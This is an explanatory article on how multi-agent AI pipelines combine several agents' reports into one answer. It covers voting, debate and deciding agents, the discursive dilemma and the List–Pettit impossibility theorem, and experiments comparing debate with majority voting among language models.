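# How multi-agent AI pipelines combine reports into one answer, and who controls it

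## How several agents' reports become one answer

A multi-agent pipeline gives one question to several AI agents and turns their responses into a single answer. An agent is a large language model, a program that generates text, together with software that lets it search, run code or take other actions. Members are the agents whose work feeds into the final answer. Each member submits a report, which consists of its answer and its stated reasons. The aggregator turns these reports into one answer. It could be, for example, a few lines of code that count votes or another language model.

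Companies use such pipelines for research, for checking software and for long programming tasks. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, attributes the gains over single agents mainly to the agents' different perspectives and the feedback they give one another. Voting or averaging can also improve results by correcting individual agents' errors, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. This works less well when agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, as agents running on similar models often are, because each extra agent then adds less information.

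Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reported that its Kimi K2.5 system can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Most academic experiments use 10 to 100 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). Nobody can read hundreds of reports for every question, so people act on whatever the last step produces.

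### The common forms

In the simplest design, agents work in parallel without reading one another's reports, and the answer with the most votes wins. This is a plurality rule; a majority rule also requires the winning answer to have votes from more than half of the agents. Some systems average numerical answers instead. Others ask each agent how confident it is and weight its vote accordingly. Tillmann describes a scheme that first adjusts the stated confidence, because language models tend to be overconfident.

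Debate adds rounds in which members read each other's reports and revise their own. It can end in consensus, where no member objects to the proposed answer. Because members may never agree, nearly every system in Tillmann's review stops after a fixed number of rounds. Often another model, the judge, then reads the exchange and decides the answer. In one of these systems, one side argues for an answer and the other against it, and the judge decides after at most five rounds. Another uses a vote or a judge only if the members fail to agree. If every member reads every other member's reports and the judge receives the whole history, the judge's input grows with the square of the number of members.

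In a layered pipeline, the first models write drafts, later ones merge or revise them without counting votes, and the last one writes the answer. In March 2026, Microsoft added a two-layer mode called Critique to Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot office software. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on the company's blog (gauravanand, 2026), one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft. A second model then checks the draft's sources, completeness and evidence and produces an improved report. The reviewer is not meant to become a second author, but the user receives the reviewer's text.

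The remaining common form has an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to specialists and usually also assembles the results. Specialists generally do not see the whole task, and Reid and colleagues warn that the orchestrator's limitations can therefore become bottlenecks for the entire system. A designer has to specify little, as a code sample in OpenAI's developer documentation shows. It asks for three agents to examine a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. It then tells the system to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return a prioritised review, but gives no rule for reconciling them.

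Real products mix these forms. One example is Anthropic's service for reviewing pull requests, launched in March 2026. Its documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step checks their candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false positives. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them as comments. heise online's *Anthropic relieves developers* attributes the merging and ranking to a final agent. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

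The service never approves or blocks a change; Anthropic leaves approval to people. But a customer can write an automatic check that reads the number of serious findings and blocks the change if there are any. The findings then pass through two aggregators, first a model that decides which ones are serious and then a fixed rule that lets any serious finding veto the change.

### Rules and deciding agents

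An aggregation rule is a function from reports to an answer. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, sets out the problem for software agents. Members answer yes or no to several questions, and the answers to some questions constrain the answers to others. The task is to find a function that turns the members' answers into one collective set that is logically consistent and still represents them. If J₁ to Jₙ are the answer sets of n members, a rule F gives the collective set

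J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ).

The same reports always give the same result, and anyone who knows F can work out the result beforehand or check it afterwards.

A deciding agent is an aggregator that is a model and uses its own judgment. It may use selection, passing on one member's report unchanged, or synthesis, writing a new answer after reading all the reports. Its answer can depend on the wording of the reports, the instructions of whoever built the system, and what the model learned in training. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same reports may produce different answers. Reid and colleagues add that a small change in phrasing can sharply alter a model's output.

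Slavkovik observed in 2016 that people seem to prefer talking a matter over to formally aggregating their opinions, and that artificial agents could not yet take such shortcuts. Language models now can, so a designer can ask a model to reconcile the reports instead of choosing a rule for combining them.

Rules and deciding agents lose different information. Counting final answers shows how many members gave each answer but discards their reasons. Voting on the reasons instead shows how much support each reason has but discards the members' own final answers. An agent that selects one report keeps that report's full reasoning but loses the reasoning in the others and the number of members who agreed. An agent that synthesizes the reports can draw on all of them, including a fact that only one member found, but its text may not show who contributed what or how the members divided.

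Some information disappears before the aggregator starts. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, built a pipeline in which agents act one after another and a trained filter determines which of their reasoning steps to store. The final model writes its answer from the stored steps only. The filter scores each new step as

λ × (relevance to the task so far) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest stored step),

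where training sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher score makes storage more likely. The design keeps the memory short and the costs down. On a standard set of programming problems it cost 31.9% less to run than the strongest competing method. But a step that repeats an earlier one is likely to vanish, and with it the evidence that two agents reached the same view, which is exactly what a vote counts. Merging duplicate findings in a code review has the same effect unless the system records how many agents found each one.

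More information can be lost between the aggregator and the user. By default, xAI's multi-agent service shows the user only the leader agent's tool calls and final response. The sub-agents' reasoning and outputs are returned only if a developer changes a setting, and then in encrypted form. The OpenAI sample likewise keeps only the final answer of the top-level, or root, agent. Model Council, another mode of Microsoft's Researcher, instead shows the full reports from a GPT model and a Claude model, along with a judge model's summary of where the two agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone.

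### The release review

A small example shows how much depends on the aggregator. Three agents judge whether a software change is safe to release, and each of them answers three questions:

- p: the tests cover the change.
- q: the change is compatible with existing data.
- r: the change is safe to release.

The team has decided in advance that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. The judgments p and q are the premises, which serve as reasons, and the judgment r is the conclusion that follows from them. The agents report as follows.

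| | p: tests cover the change | q: compatible with existing data | r: safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

Each agent's answers are consistent, since B finds a fault in the data handling, C finds one in the tests, and either fault makes a release unsafe. The answers in the bottom row are inconsistent, because the majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on linked questions contradict each other even though every member is consistent. Slavkovik describes the same pattern among three judges in a contract case, and a later theorem shows that it is not specific to this table.

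The team still needs an answer, and it depends on the aggregator.

| Aggregator | Result | Grounds that come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based procedure: members vote on r only | block | none |
| Premise-based procedure: members vote on p and q, and r follows | approve | tests and data both in order |
| Selection of A's report | approve | tests and data both in order |
| Selection of B's report | block | incompatible data |
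| Selection of C's report | block | inadequate tests |
| Synthesis | approve, block or something new | whatever the deciding agent writes |

The vote on r blocks the release without identifying a fault to repair, because most agents think the tests are fine and most think the data are fine. The premise-based procedure gives clear grounds for approval, but it approves a change that two of the three agents consider unsafe. Selection can yield either verdict. The choice of report matters even between the two that block the release, because engineers would work on the data format if given B's report and write more tests if given C's.

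Synthesis might produce "release with caveats", such as releasing to a few users while someone adds the missing tests, even if no agent held that view. This may be a sensible compromise, or it may gloss over a real fault. It also doesn't answer the yes-or-no question the agents considered, so if an automatic deployment system is waiting for the result, somebody has to decide whether "with caveats" counts as a yes.

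Debate would change the reports before any of these aggregators used them. If B convinces A that the data are incompatible, two agents reject q, all three reject r, and both voting procedures block the release. If A convinces B that the data are compatible, two agents accept p, all three accept q, two accept r, and both procedures approve the release. Debate removes the contradiction in both cases, but whether the release is approved depends on which agent changes its mind.

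The example also assumes that all three agents answer all three questions. In a pipeline of specialists, one agent may look only at the tests and another only at the data, so neither premise can be decided by majority vote. A rule can still combine their verdicts, for example by blocking the release if any agent objects.

The first table doesn't show whether the change is safe. If A is right, the vote on r delays a safe release, but if B or C is right, the votes on p and q allow an unsafe one.

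There are four main positions on what a pipeline should do with reports like these. The first is to count the final answers, because people act on the verdict and each agent has already weighed its own reasons. The second is to settle the reasons first and derive the verdict from them, so that the decision rests on reasons that a majority accepts and others can check. The third is to have one deciding agent read everything and choose or write the answer, because it can weigh the quality of an argument, whereas a count treats all reports alike. The fourth is to pass the disagreement on to someone who can look into it, rather than force a single answer out of conflicting reports.

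## Why no rule can follow every vote and stay consistent

The contradiction in the release review also arises in courts where several judges sit together, and legal scholars found it there decades ago. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) objected that theories of judging dealt with a single judge, although appeal courts almost always decide in panels. They also distinguished judgments from preferences. Neither person is wrong if one prefers meat and the other prefers fish, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one is mistaken and both have a reason to think again. Three stewards who rule on whether one jockey cut off another are making judgments, which the race organisers collect to find out what happened. Agents that review a software change are making judgments too, and theirs are collected for the same purpose.

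In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) explored what lawyers now call the doctrinal paradox, in which the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures can lead a court to opposite verdicts, as they do in the release review. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges' votes match those of agents A, B and C, with p standing for the contract, q for the breach and r for liability. Kornhauser and Sager held that neither method is always better. They proposed that judges who face the paradox take a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing such things as whether the outcome or its rationale matters more. In a pipeline, whoever writes the aggregator chooses the method in advance for every case.

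In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to any group that decides on the basis of reasons, according to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018). Pettit also shifted attention from the clash between two voting methods to the contradiction within the whole set of statements that the group accepts. That contradiction remains no matter which statements are premises and which is the conclusion.

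Inconsistency can also arise when the questions come up at different times. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against the cuts, the party could be left with three inconsistent commitments. A pipeline that keeps its earlier verdicts can have the same problem from one task to the next.

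### The theorem

The party example comes from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), which examines whether some rule other than majority voting avoids the contradiction. The paper considers a group of at least two members who judge at least four statements: p, q, "both p and q", and "not both". In the release review, "both" amounts to r, the claim that the change is safe, and "not both" to blocking the release.

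Let Jᵢ be the set of statements that member i accepts, and let ¬φ be the negation of a statement φ. A set of judgments is complete if it contains φ or ¬φ for every statement φ under consideration, and consistent if it contains no contradiction. List and Pettit also assume that members accept whatever follows from their other judgments. A rule F turns the members' sets into a collective set J, and it should meet four conditions.

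- Universal domain: the rule works for any reports, provided that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent. In symbols, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exists for every combination of such sets.
- Collective rationality: the group meets the same standard as its members. J contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every φ, and it contains every statement under consideration that follows from J.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member submitted which report. F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(Jσ(1), …, Jσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members.
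- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for all statements. Let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 if not. Then there is a single function f such that φ is in J exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1.

Systematicity combines two demands. Independence means votes on p and q do not affect the group's verdict on r. Neutrality means the group uses the same standard for every statement, so if two votes are enough to accept p, two are enough to accept "not both". List and Pettit consider universal domain hard to dispute and anonymity compelling, but they concede systematicity is more controversial.

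Majority voting satisfies universal domain (at least in odd groups, which have no ties), anonymity and systematicity. Rules that require two thirds of the votes, or all of them, also satisfy these three conditions. List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions.

### The proof

The release review is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Each agent's judgments are complete and consistent, so universal domain requires the rule to produce a result. The agents support the four statements as follows.

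| Statement | Accepted by | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| p: tests cover the change | A, B | 2 |
| q: compatible with existing data | A, C | 2 |
| both (the change is safe) | A | 1 |
| not both (the change is unsafe) | B, C | 2 |

Systematicity lets the verdict on a statement depend only on which agents support it, and anonymity narrows this to how many agents support it. Since p, q and "not both" have two supporters each, the group must accept all three or reject all three.

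If the group accepts all three claims, it holds that the tests cover the change, that the data are compatible, and that these are not both true, which is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, then rejecting "not both" commits it to "both", because its judgments must be complete. But the first claim follows from "both", and the group has rejected that claim. Collective rationality fails in either case.

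The argument also applies to rules other than majority voting. For example, a unanimity rule accepts none of the four statements, so it leaves every question open. A rule that accepts any statement that at least one agent accepts contradicts itself by accepting both "both" and "not both".

Adding two members at a time extends the proof to larger odd groups. One member of each new pair accepts both premises, p and q, and the other rejects both and so accepts "not both". Each pair therefore adds one supporter to each of the three statements. Each statement has three supporters in a group of five and four in a group of seven, which is still a majority, so the same contradiction follows.

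An even group fails because of a tie. If half of the members accept "both" and the other half accept "not both", the two statements have equal support, so the rule must treat them alike. Accepting the two statements is inconsistent, and rejecting them leaves the question open. Odd groups also fail, even though they have no ties when every member answers every question, so the theorem is not only about ties.

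*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), a second paper with the same main title, traced the problem to the information that vote counts leave out. We can compare A, B and C with three other agents.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | yes | yes | no |
| Agent E | yes | yes | no |
| Agent F | no | no | yes |
| Votes for yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

D, E and F each contradict the team's definition of r. D and E accept both premises but reject the conclusion, while F rejects both premises but accepts the conclusion. Their vote totals are the same as those of A, B and C, who are each consistent, so a rule that uses only the totals must give both groups the same answer.

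List and Pettit leave open how to interpret this. One can keep the conditions and explain the paradox by the lost information, or conclude that a rule that ignores whether its inputs make sense was never likely to guarantee that its output does. The second interpretation is more useful for pipelines, because reports contain much more than totals, and a designer can choose an aggregator that uses the connections between an agent's answers.

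### Which questions are affected

Before any agent reports, a designer can check whether a set of questions is at risk. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out the test, which is to look for a minimally inconsistent set of three or more statements. Such a set is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one statement is removed. In the release review, the set is {p, q, ¬r}: the change has good tests, its data is compatible, and it is unsafe. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot.

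Majority voting stays consistent when the questions constrain each other only in pairs, because any two majorities share at least one agent, and a consistent agent never accepts two statements that contradict each other. For instance, "the change alters the database" may imply "the change needs a migration plan", and majority voting handles that pair safely. Three majorities may have no agent in common, so together they can accept three statements that no consistent agent would. In the release review, A and B form the majority for p, A and C for q, and B and C for ¬r, so no agent has to hold all three views.

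Majority voting on questions that fail the test cannot guarantee consistency for all possible reports. Contradictions may still be uncommon, and agents that largely agree may never produce one.

### When only a dictatorship is left

Anonymity rules out a privileged member from the start, so it is natural to ask which rules become possible without it. The answer is discouraging. Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006 that, for the kinds of questions List and Pettit considered, the remaining conditions leave only dictatorships. A dictatorship is a rule under which

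F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = Jᵢ

for one fixed member i, whatever the others report. Nehring and Puppe established the same result for every set of questions that contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more statements. They added one condition, monotonicity: if the group accepts a statement, it still accepts it when one more member does.

The release review illustrates how one member ends up with all the power. A set of members is decisive if the group accepts any statement that exactly those members accept. If A and B together are decisive, and A and C together are too, then the group accepts p on the votes of A and B, and q on the votes of A and C. Since r follows from p and q, the group must also accept r. But only A accepts r, so A alone must be decisive.

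List uses the same construction to show that the overlap of any two decisive sets is itself decisive. Taking overlaps repeatedly gives a decisive set contained in all the others. This set cannot be empty, since otherwise the group would accept statements that nobody accepts, along with their negations. Because the group has to accept either a statement or its negation, for any member of this set, either that member alone is decisive or everyone else in the group together is. The member belongs to every decisive set, so the others cannot be decisive without them. The member is therefore decisive alone, and by monotonicity nobody else's vote matters.

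Other versions keep independence but drop neutrality, so a rule may set different standards for different statements. They also require the group to accept whatever all its members accept. Mongin calls these results the canonical theorem of the field. They lead to dictatorship only if the questions are more tightly connected, with a chain of implications running from every statement to every other. Each implication holds with the help of other statements under consideration.

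The release review does not meet that requirement, because the team fixed the definition of r in advance. A veto rule therefore works. Under this rule, the group accepts p, q or r only if all agents do. All agents accept r exactly when they all accept both p and q, so the group's answers are always consistent. The group gives each agent equal weight and decides each question separately, but the rule is not neutral, since a yes needs every vote and a no needs only one. With A, B and C, the group would block the release and report inadequate tests and incompatible data, although two of the three agents deny each fault. If the agents also voted on the definition of r, the questions would be connected tightly enough for the canonical theorem to apply, and the veto rule would no longer guarantee consistency.

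### The escape routes

A pipeline still has to produce an answer, so its designer has to give up at least one condition. Giving up consistency has little appeal, because nobody can act on an instruction to both release and block a change.

One option is to restrict the inputs. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) identified a pattern of reports, called unidimensional alignment, for which majority voting is always consistent. Reports fit this pattern if the members can be placed in a single order from left to right so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every statement, so the group's judgments are the same as that member's, which are consistent.

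Agents A, B and C do not fit on such a line. With A in the middle, both agents at the ends reject r, which A accepts. In the middle, B would likewise disagree with both ends about q, and C would about p. If C came to agree with B that the data were incompatible, the order A, B, C would work. The majority would then accept p and reject q and r, as B does.

Discussion may bring members into alignment. List and Pettit mention it as a way to make opinions converge, though they note doubts about whether it does. The debate systems described earlier try something similar with agents. But a designer cannot know in advance that the reports will align, so the pipeline needs a fallback for when they do not. Alignment is also a stricter condition than consistency requires. Majority votes stay consistent, for example, if every minimally inconsistent set contains two statements that no single member accepts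 together.

Another option is to let the group take no view on some questions. Under a unanimity rule, the group accepts only what every member accepts, and it can never contradict itself. As a group, A, B and C would have no verdict on p, q or r. But List reports that if the group must still accept everything that follows from its judgments, only oligarchies meet the other conditions of the dictatorship results. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly what all members of a fixed set accept. If the rule must also treat all members alike, that set includes everyone, and the rule is unanimity again. Thresholds below unanimity can also guarantee consistency if the group need not accept everything that follows from its judgments.

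List considers it most promising to give up independence and let the answer to one question affect the answer to another. The premise-based procedure does this. A more general version takes the questions in a fixed order. The group follows the majority on each question unless earlier answers already settle it. In the release review the order decides everything:

| Order of questions | Collective answers | Same as the report of |
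|---|---|---|
| p, q, then r | tests fine, data fine, approve | A |
| p, r, then q | tests fine, data incompatible, block | B |
| q, r, then p | data fine, tests inadequate, block | C |

Whoever sets the order therefore chooses between the three reports. List and Pettit point out that logic does not require deciding the premises before the verdict, though that order may seem obvious. Someone who is more certain that the change is unsafe than that the tests are good can reason backwards from the verdict and reject one of the premises.

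Deriving the conclusion from majority votes on the premises can also overrule every member at once. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to make this sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each premise passes two to one, so the premise-based procedure approves it. This cannot happen with only two premises, as in the release review, because at least one member must belong to both majorities, and that member accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion.

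A designer who does not want to put any question first can look for the consistent set of answers closest to the reports as a whole. Slavkovik describes one such rule, which picks the set whose answers have the most total support. For A, B and C, it produces a three-way tie, because adopting any agent's full report goes against four of the nine individual answers, while rejecting p, q and r together goes against five. Whether the change is released then depends on the tie-break. Rules that give up independence also give members opportunities to misreport their judgments.

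The last option is to give up anonymity and appoint someone to decide. List and Pettit compare this person's authority to that of company directors and suggest that it can be limited. The person might step in only when the votes contradict each other, and members might have a right of appeal.

### Questions with many possible values

Agents often report quantities, such as a cost, a probability or a severity rating, rather than yes or no. Dietrich and List (2026) extended the theory to such questions in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* and found the same obstacle. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which equals the first two multiplied together.

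| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Every expert's figures multiply correctly, but the collective figures do not. Multiplying the median output by the median workforce gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP figure is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, but the average GDP figure is 3,016 billion.

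Dietrich and List proved that no rule avoids this in general. Their theorem covers any problem in which three or more questions jointly constrain one another. It keeps universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity, and it requires independence between questions. Two further conditions replace the neutrality part of systematicity:

- Pairwise neutrality: if the members are split between two complete sets of answers and the two camps swap answers, the collective answer switches too.
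- Reinforcement monotonicity: the collective answer stays the same if a member adopts it.

Averaging fails the latter condition. If half of a group answers 10 and the other half answers 20, the average is 15, but that average changes if one member switches to 15.

Taking the median answer to each question meets every condition except collective rationality. (The rule that Slavkovik describes is also called the median rule, but it compares whole sets of answers.) With an odd number of members, the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. A few absurd estimates barely move it. The answers only need an order from low to high, so the median also works for severity ratings such as "minor", "serious" and "critical", which have no average. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that around 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the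 weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

Large groups can overcome the inconsistency under ideal conditions. Members must judge independently, and each must have a better than even chance of not overestimating a value and also a better than even chance of not underestimating it. The medians then converge on the true values as the group grows, and the true values are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because people share evidence and influence one another. Agents built on similar models are not independent either. Adding members can still improve accuracy on questions where they tend to be competent, but accuracy usually levels off below certainty because misleading evidence can fool most of them at once.

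The two ways of restoring consistency here resemble those for yes-or-no questions. The medians are consistent if, for any two members, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. The same member then gives the median answer to every question, so the group adopts that member's figures. The experts do not meet this condition, since expert 2 gives the lowest figure for output per worker and the highest for the number of workers.

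Alternatively, the group can take medians for some quantities and calculate the rest. Using the medians for output per worker and workforce gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. Using the medians for workforce and GDP instead gives an output per worker of about 111,500 euros, well above the median of 106,000. The choice is easy if some quantities clearly determine the others, but Dietrich and List warn that there may be no such quantities in complex systems such as the economy or the climate.

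### Why a deciding agent is not a dictator by proof

In these theorems, a dictator is a fixed member whose report becomes the answer regardless of what the others report. A model with the final say need not be a dictator in this sense, because it may select A's report in one case and C's in the next, or write an answer nobody proposed.

The theorems also apply only to rules, which take the members' judgments and nothing else as input. A deciding agent with views of its own responds to other things too, such as the wording of the reports, so it may give different answers to two sets of reports that contain the same judgments. If it does, its answers are not a function F of the judgments, and the conditions don't apply. If its answer is coherent, that is because the agent reasoned coherently, which the theorems don't guarantee.

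The theory does cover some deciding agents. An agent that is also a member and always adopts its own report is a dictator, though that is because someone designed the pipeline that way. An agent that receives only the yes-or-no answers, and always responds to the same answers in the same way, is in effect a rule. It must therefore break at least one of the four conditions, and if it judges r based on p and q, it gives up systematicity. For other deciding agents, experiments are needed to find out how closely they follow the reports.

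The four positions differ in what they give up:

| Position | Condition given up | Release review |
|---|---|---|
| Count the final answers | Completeness, since the group takes no view on the reasons, and systematicity, since only r goes to a vote | block, with no view on p or q |
| Settle the reasons first | Systematicity, since the votes on r do not count | approve |
| Let one agent decide | None by proof, if the agent uses its own judgment; anonymity, if a fixed member's report always wins | approve, block or something new |
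| Pass the disagreement on | Completeness, since disputed questions stay open | no verdict until someone looks into p and q |

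## The case for counting final answers

The vote on r in the release review blocks the change without identifying a fault, but supporters of voting on the verdict see no harm in that. B and C don't need to agree on their reasons, because the change is unsafe if either is right.

A vote also requires almost no work beyond the members' own, and anyone can repeat the count. No single agent controls the decision. In an odd-sized group that votes yes or no, one member can change the outcome only if the others are evenly split.

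The most important argument for voting is about accuracy, because a group that votes can be right more often than any of its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of members answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with the same probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right with probability

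P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. If p is above one half, P rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

If three members are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 83.7% with five such members and 90.1% with nine. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time.

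With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If each member has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong ones, a large independent group will almost certainly choose correctly. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of this for N members and K possible answers. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

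1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

In the example with four answers, Δ is 0.2, so this guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 members. Smaller groups can still do well, and the paper gives a sharper bound for them.

### From repeated samples to debate

Voting became common in language models through self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. One model works through the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the method selects the most frequent final answer. This is a conclusion-based procedure whose members are all copies of one model.

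Copies of a model that debate before voting might correct each other's mistakes. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debate from that of voting. They had five agents running on the same model answer questions from seven test sets, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about which of two responses is better. They either counted the agents' first answers or let the agents debate for two, three or five rounds before counting. In some debates, every agent read all the other agents' answers. In others, each agent read only a few, or a central agent merged the answers after each round.

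| Average accuracy over seven test sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate with a central agent, best result | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Debate without a central agent, best result | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote's lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Both are small models from 2024, but a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave similar results on the two test sets the researchers tried, with the vote level with debate or slightly ahead. Debate beat the vote, 84.2% to 82.4%, when agents with different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, answered medical questions.

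Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent attaches a weight to each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After a round of debate, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose an agent's weights are 7 for the correct answer and a total of 3 for all the others, so that it is right 70% of the time, and it reads five answers from agents with the same weights. On average 3.5 of those answers are correct, so the correct answer's expected share of the weight becomes (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 70%. The share may rise or fall in a single debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. In this model, debate therefore adds nothing to accuracy on average, and the gain over a single agent comes from counting several answers. In the experiments,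 the agents' average accuracy also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

This proof assumes that agents treat each other's answers only as votes and do not judge the arguments. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove the opposite result from different assumptions. In their model, agents use each other's responses to work out how to interpret the task, and at least one of the first responses fits the right interpretation better than any wrong one. Debate is then more likely to reach the correct answer than a vote on the first answers. They also report that debate was more accurate than majority voting in their experiments. The two proofs differ in whether they assume agents can tell a good argument from a bad one, and stronger models may be better at this than those Choi and colleagues tested.

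Choi and colleagues estimated how much such an ability would help by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires already knowing the answers. Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%. They then tried a practical substitute, in which an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Average accuracy was then about 76%, no better than with the plain vote.

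*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares having agents vote after a discussion with having them talk until they agree. Three agents with different expert roles, all running on the same Llama 3 model, answered questions from six test sets, and only the decision procedure changed. Under voting, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on one another's final solutions. Under consensus, the discussion ended as soon as enough agents endorsed the current answer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning tests, while consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on the three knowledge tests.

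Two thirds of voting's gain on reasoning came from one test about murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. The small model had trouble following that test's instructions under consensus. The 70-billion-parameter model did not, and with it consensus was slightly ahead on the mysteries (60.9% to 59.6%). Voting kept a large lead only in reading comprehension (69.9 to 56.4).

The experiments better support the idea that members should work independently. On questions that require several reasoning steps, adding agents tended to raise accuracy, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower it. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when agents could see one another's solutions but not discuss them. The type of ballot also matters. When agents could approve as many solutions as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions on one knowledge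 test ended without a decision.

### When members make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors, but language models often fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of these shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

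The effective number of votes is the number of independent members that would provide as much information as the actual panel. For k members it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members are always wrong on the same items. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

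The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two further sets of 1,000 items the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

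Using models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of these "errors" may reflect a consistent difference in how models and people read ambiguous sentences, since in about half of the mistakes on sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong, the models saw a contradiction where people saw none. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

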